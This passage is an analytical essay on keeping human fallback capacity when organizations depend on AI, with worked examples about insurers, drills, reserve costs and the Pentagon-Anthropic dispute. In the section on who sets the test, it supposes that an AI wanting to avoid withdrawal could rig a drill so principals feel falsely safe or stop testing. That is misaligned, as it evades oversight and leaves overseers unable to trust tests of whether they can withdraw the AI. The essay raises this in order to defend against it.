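At first, it was unclear whether the Pentagon's alternatives to Anthropic would differ from it on the point in dispute. Michigan Public's *President Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he shared Anthropic's "red lines" on military use. But OpenAI, Google and xAI had all agreed to let the military use their tools in any lawful scenario.

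Models from different companies may also make the same mistakes. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that they choose identical wrong answers more often than chance would predict, and warns against measuring diversity by the number of suppliers. An industry may also end up with one AI because every firm picked the best one. But *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) finds that conclusions about excessive agreement can change drastically depending on how much agreement is expected from independent models, and on which models and questions are compared. An insurer should therefore test how often its models make the same mistakes on its own cases.

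Suppose the insurer's current AI misses 5% of forged invoices, and so does the proposed replacement. If the two make mistakes independently, both would miss 0.25% of forgeries. If the replacement misses half of the forgeries that the current AI misses, both would miss 2.5%, ten times as many. The insurer can estimate this overlap by testing the replacement on forgeries that the current AI missed. It needs to have found those forgeries some other way, probably through people who know what one looks like.

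Changing AI systems can also make human checks less useful for a while. In Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, the researcher Lauren Kahn worries that people will look for Claude's mistakes while its replacement makes different ones. An organization where nobody knows the underlying work would find it even harder to judge the new AI, so some human skill is useful even if the principals never intend to go back to manual work.

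The organization could also fall back on older software, which wouldn't share a modern model's faults but could handle only the cases its rules cover. A contractor could take over the work if its own staff don't depend on the same AI and not too many other clients need help at once. The organization could also do less work, or work more cautiously. In Gan and Gan's illustration, the people with the least practice could raise their error detection from 21.5% to 50.6% by accepting false alarms in 20% of sound cases instead of 5%. A bank that did this would stop four times as many legitimate payments, which might be tolerable for a week.

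Principals therefore need a way to do their critical work that doesn't share the AI's fault and can start before serious harm occurs. If they distrust all advanced AI and the work needs judgment, they will usually need people to do it.

### Skills nobody misses

Telephone operators once connected calls by hand. No workforce could do that for today's calls, yet hardly anyone thinks telephone companies have lost control of their switches. Societies abandon skills all the time, and keeping them all would be wasteful. Some organizations will have been run by AI from the start, so they will have no manual capacity to lose.

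The telephone comparison works because engineers can specify exactly what a switch should do, test it, and replace it if it fails. An AI system that decides which patients to treat first is harder to test, since people may disagree about the right answer and the system may behave differently in untested cases. If researchers could show that such a system was as dependable as a telephone switch, the case for keeping a human reserve would be much weaker. Mitchell and colleagues consider a similar objection, that better-aligned AI will make human oversight obsolete. They reply that the objection assumes advances nobody has yet demonstrated, and that systems flexible enough to serve people with conflicting needs will sometimes fail.

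A reserve is probably worth keeping where an interruption would soon hurt people and no independent substitute could start in time. Emergency medicine and water supply often meet both conditions, while writing advertisements meets neither. *When Not to Automate* (2026) offers a way to score this for individual jobs:

recovery risk = 0.5 × backup score + 0.5 × (1 − tolerable hours of downtime ÷ 48)

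The backup score is 0.3 if a manual process exists and 0.7 if it doesn't, and any downtime above 48 hours counts as 48. Without a backup, a job that can stop for only an hour scores 0.84, and one that can stop for two days scores 0.35. With a backup, they score 0.64 and 0.15. Urgency affects the score more than the backup does, which seems right for deciding where to look first. But the score can't replace a drill, because a procedure that nobody has tried for four years gets the same backup score as one that staff used last week.

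An organization can keep the reserve without preserving the old job. Gan and Gan point out that simulations and designed exercises might maintain people's ability to find errors after AI has taken over routine production. The organization would need to test, for each task, whether they cover enough of the cases that come up in real work.

For some organizations, an orderly shutdown is a more sensible standard than full manual operation. An AI-run investment fund could pass if its few employees can sell its holdings and return the clients' money. They would need access to the accounts, a list of clients and enough time, but they wouldn't have to match the AI's trading. This standard also works for organizations that have never done the job manually, because people only have to meet the commitments the organization has already made.

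An insurer would find an orderly shutdown much harder. Suppose it receives 600 urgent claims a day, each adjuster can settle ten a day, and its one-year policies started evenly throughout the past year. If it stops selling policies today, claims will fall steadily to zero over the next 12 months. It will still need 60 adjusters on the first day, as many as in normal operation, and 30 after six months. It could transfer its policies to another insurer, but if all insurers had withdrawn the same AI, they might all lack spare adjusters. A hospital can't close to its patients either, unless other hospitals have room. For both, manual capacity remains the better standard, at least for urgent work.

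An organization also has options between running an AI fully and shutting it down. *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (2026) uses "intervenability" for something that emergency shutdowns, workarounds and reconfiguration don't cover. For example, an insurer might let its adjusters take over large claims while the AI handles the rest. That would help if the AI mishandled large claims, but not if it were untrustworthy in general.

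### Who sets the test

Managers and staff both have reasons to make a drill easy. Mitchell and colleagues warn that measures of human oversight are subject to Goodhart's law, under which a measure tends to become less reliable once people have a reason to improve their scores on it.

A drill is also harder to trust in an AI-run organization, where the AI might choose the cases, schedule the drill and write the report. It could bias the test without intending to deceive, for example by leaving out types of claim that it doesn't recognize as difficult. If it had a reason to avoid being withdrawn, it could make the drill so easy that the principals felt safe, or so disruptive that they never tried another.

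Outside scorers can fix much of this, especially if they choose the cases themselves. Suppose 5% of an insurer's real claims are hard, but only 1% of those the AI offers for the drill are. If the 40 claims in the drill are drawn at random from the AI's selection, there is a 67% chance that none are hard. If the scorers draw 40 at random from the incoming mail instead, the chance is 13%.

Mitchell and colleagues also suggest planting known mistakes in an AI's output to see whether people catch them, and ensuring that the people who oversee an AI don't benefit from approving its work. The same separation would make sense for the scorers, so that a consultant who hopes to sell the insurer more AI isn't grading how well the insurer manages without it.

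But even honest scorers can test only the situations they think of, and participants will usually know they are in a drill and that the AI will soon be back. If the AI has kept the only records, scorers may have no independent version to check them against. They may use the same AI to grade the answers, or lose their own skill as they rely on it. Scorers also can't make principals act on a bad result. Gan and Gan cite a 2016 audit which found that the US aviation regulator was poorly placed to determine how often airline pilots flew by hand. The auditors reported that nobody was measuring this, but they did not supply the missing figures.

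### What a reserve costs and what it is worth

If each of the 60 adjusters costs $100,000 a year, keeping them all as a full-time reserve costs $6 million a year, or about $27 per claim at 600 urgent claims a day. A competitor without a reserve could charge less. Kulveit and colleagues expect this sort of pressure to push people out of the economy. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026) reaches a similar result in a mathematical model of an organization that minimizes costs. In that model, once AI becomes cheaper than a person, after allowing for risk, the work returns to that person only if something else changes, such as regulation, the risk of using AI or the person's skills.

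However, the reserve adjusters could spend most of their time on other useful work. According to Gan and Gan, licensed nuclear operators in the United States keep their active status by working at least seven eight-hour or five 12-hour shifts in the role each quarter. That is about 11% of full-time hours. If the insurer's 60 adjusters had other jobs in the company and spent 11% of their time settling claims without AI, the practice would cost about $660,000 a year, or $3 per urgent claim. This assumes that the company has suitable jobs for them, and nobody has shown that the nuclear standard is right for claims work.

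Gan and Gan show why the insurer can't replace a reserve of capable staff with a plan to retrain people when it needs them. If staff lose 10% of their capability each period and new training takes four periods to have any effect, the organization goes through three rounds of loss first. To have 1 unit of capability left after them, it must start with 1 ÷ 0.9³, or about 1.37 units.

A reserve can also be worth having even if the insurer never uses it, because it makes a threat to leave more credible. Suppose leaving its AI supplier would cost the insurer $40 million without a reserve and $8 million with one. At the next renewal, the supplier could raise its total price by almost the full cost of leaving before the insurer would do better to leave. If the two sides typically settle halfway, the increase would be $20 million without the reserve and $4 million with it. The reserve would then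 save $16 million per contract, or $4 million a year if contracts last four years. That is about six times the cost of practice.

The reserve gives the insurer leverage over price only if the supplier knows about it and believes it would work, so the insurer would benefit from publishing the results of a drill scored by outsiders. A second AI supplier could provide much of the same leverage, probably at lower cost. Manual capacity adds the most when all the suppliers want the same terms, or when the dispute is about whether to use AI at all.

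The Pentagon had little of either kind of leverage when its dispute began. Michael later said it was a mistake to have been "solely reliant on one model." In Axios' *Pentagon threatens Anthropic punishment* (2026), a senior official said competing models were "just behind" for specialized government uses, which made an abrupt switch harder. Anthropic could also afford to lose the contract, which was worth up to $200 million, because its annual revenue was $14 billion.

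Fortune's *pentagon officially defines anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) quotes the Pentagon as saying that a vendor must not "insert itself into the chain of command" by restricting lawful uses. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that the company's exceptions covered broad areas of use, not operational decisions. Whoever was right, a tested alternative would have let the Pentagon leave Anthropic faster. Being able to leave gives customers leverage to demand either more safety restrictions or fewer, so a tested alternative isn't a safety measure in itself.

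Competitors are less likely to drop their reserves if a regulator requires all of them to keep reserves. *The Silent Cost of Artificial Intelligence Assistance* (2026) calls oversight that ignores people's ability "compliance theater." It proposes that organizations using high-risk AI report their operators' capability over time, not only at initial certification. Such a rule would spread the cost across an industry, but it wouldn't stop competition from countries without one.

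### How to read the results

A failed drill is usually more informative than a passed one, because organizations tend to make drills easy. Suppose principals initially think there is a 50% chance that their staff could take over. The table uses invented pass rates to show how one pass or failure should change that estimate.

| Type of drill | Pass rate if staff are capable | Pass rate if they aren't | Chance they are capable after a pass | Chance after a failure |
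|---|---|---|---|---|
| Announced and easy | 95% | 60% | 61% | 11% |
| Unannounced, with outside scorers | 80% | 10% | 89% | 18% |

A pass in the easy drill raises the estimate only from 50% to 61%, so it should give principals little reassurance. A pass in the harder drill is good evidence that staff could do the work, but little evidence that the principals would learn of a real fault or that the AI would stop.

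A falling score can be informative even if the test isn't very good. If the questions are too easy every year, scores will be too high, but a decline will still show up unless the questions are so easy that everyone passes. Principals should be more suspicious of a rising score, since managers have many reasons to make a test easier and few to make it harder, though a department that wants a bigger budget might gain from doing badly.

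How much a decline in manual capacity matters depends on the organization's other options. If the process can stop safely, or an independent replacement is ready, principals might reasonably accept a lower score. But a decline in people's ability to carry out a critical process is a serious warning about control if every available replacement shares the same possible fault.

When an organization publishes no drill results, outsiders learn little about whether it could run without AI unless capable organizations usually publish theirs. If 60% of capable organizations published results and 10% of the others did, an outsider who began with a 50% estimate that the organization was capable would lower it to 31%. If the figures were 5% and 1%, the estimate would fall only to 49%. Few organizations publish such results today, so a lack of published results is very weak evidence that an organization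 couldn't run without AI.

The principals are in a better position because they can order a drill themselves. If managers reply that switching the AI off for a single day would be too dangerous, the principals have good reason to doubt that they could withdraw it in a crisis.
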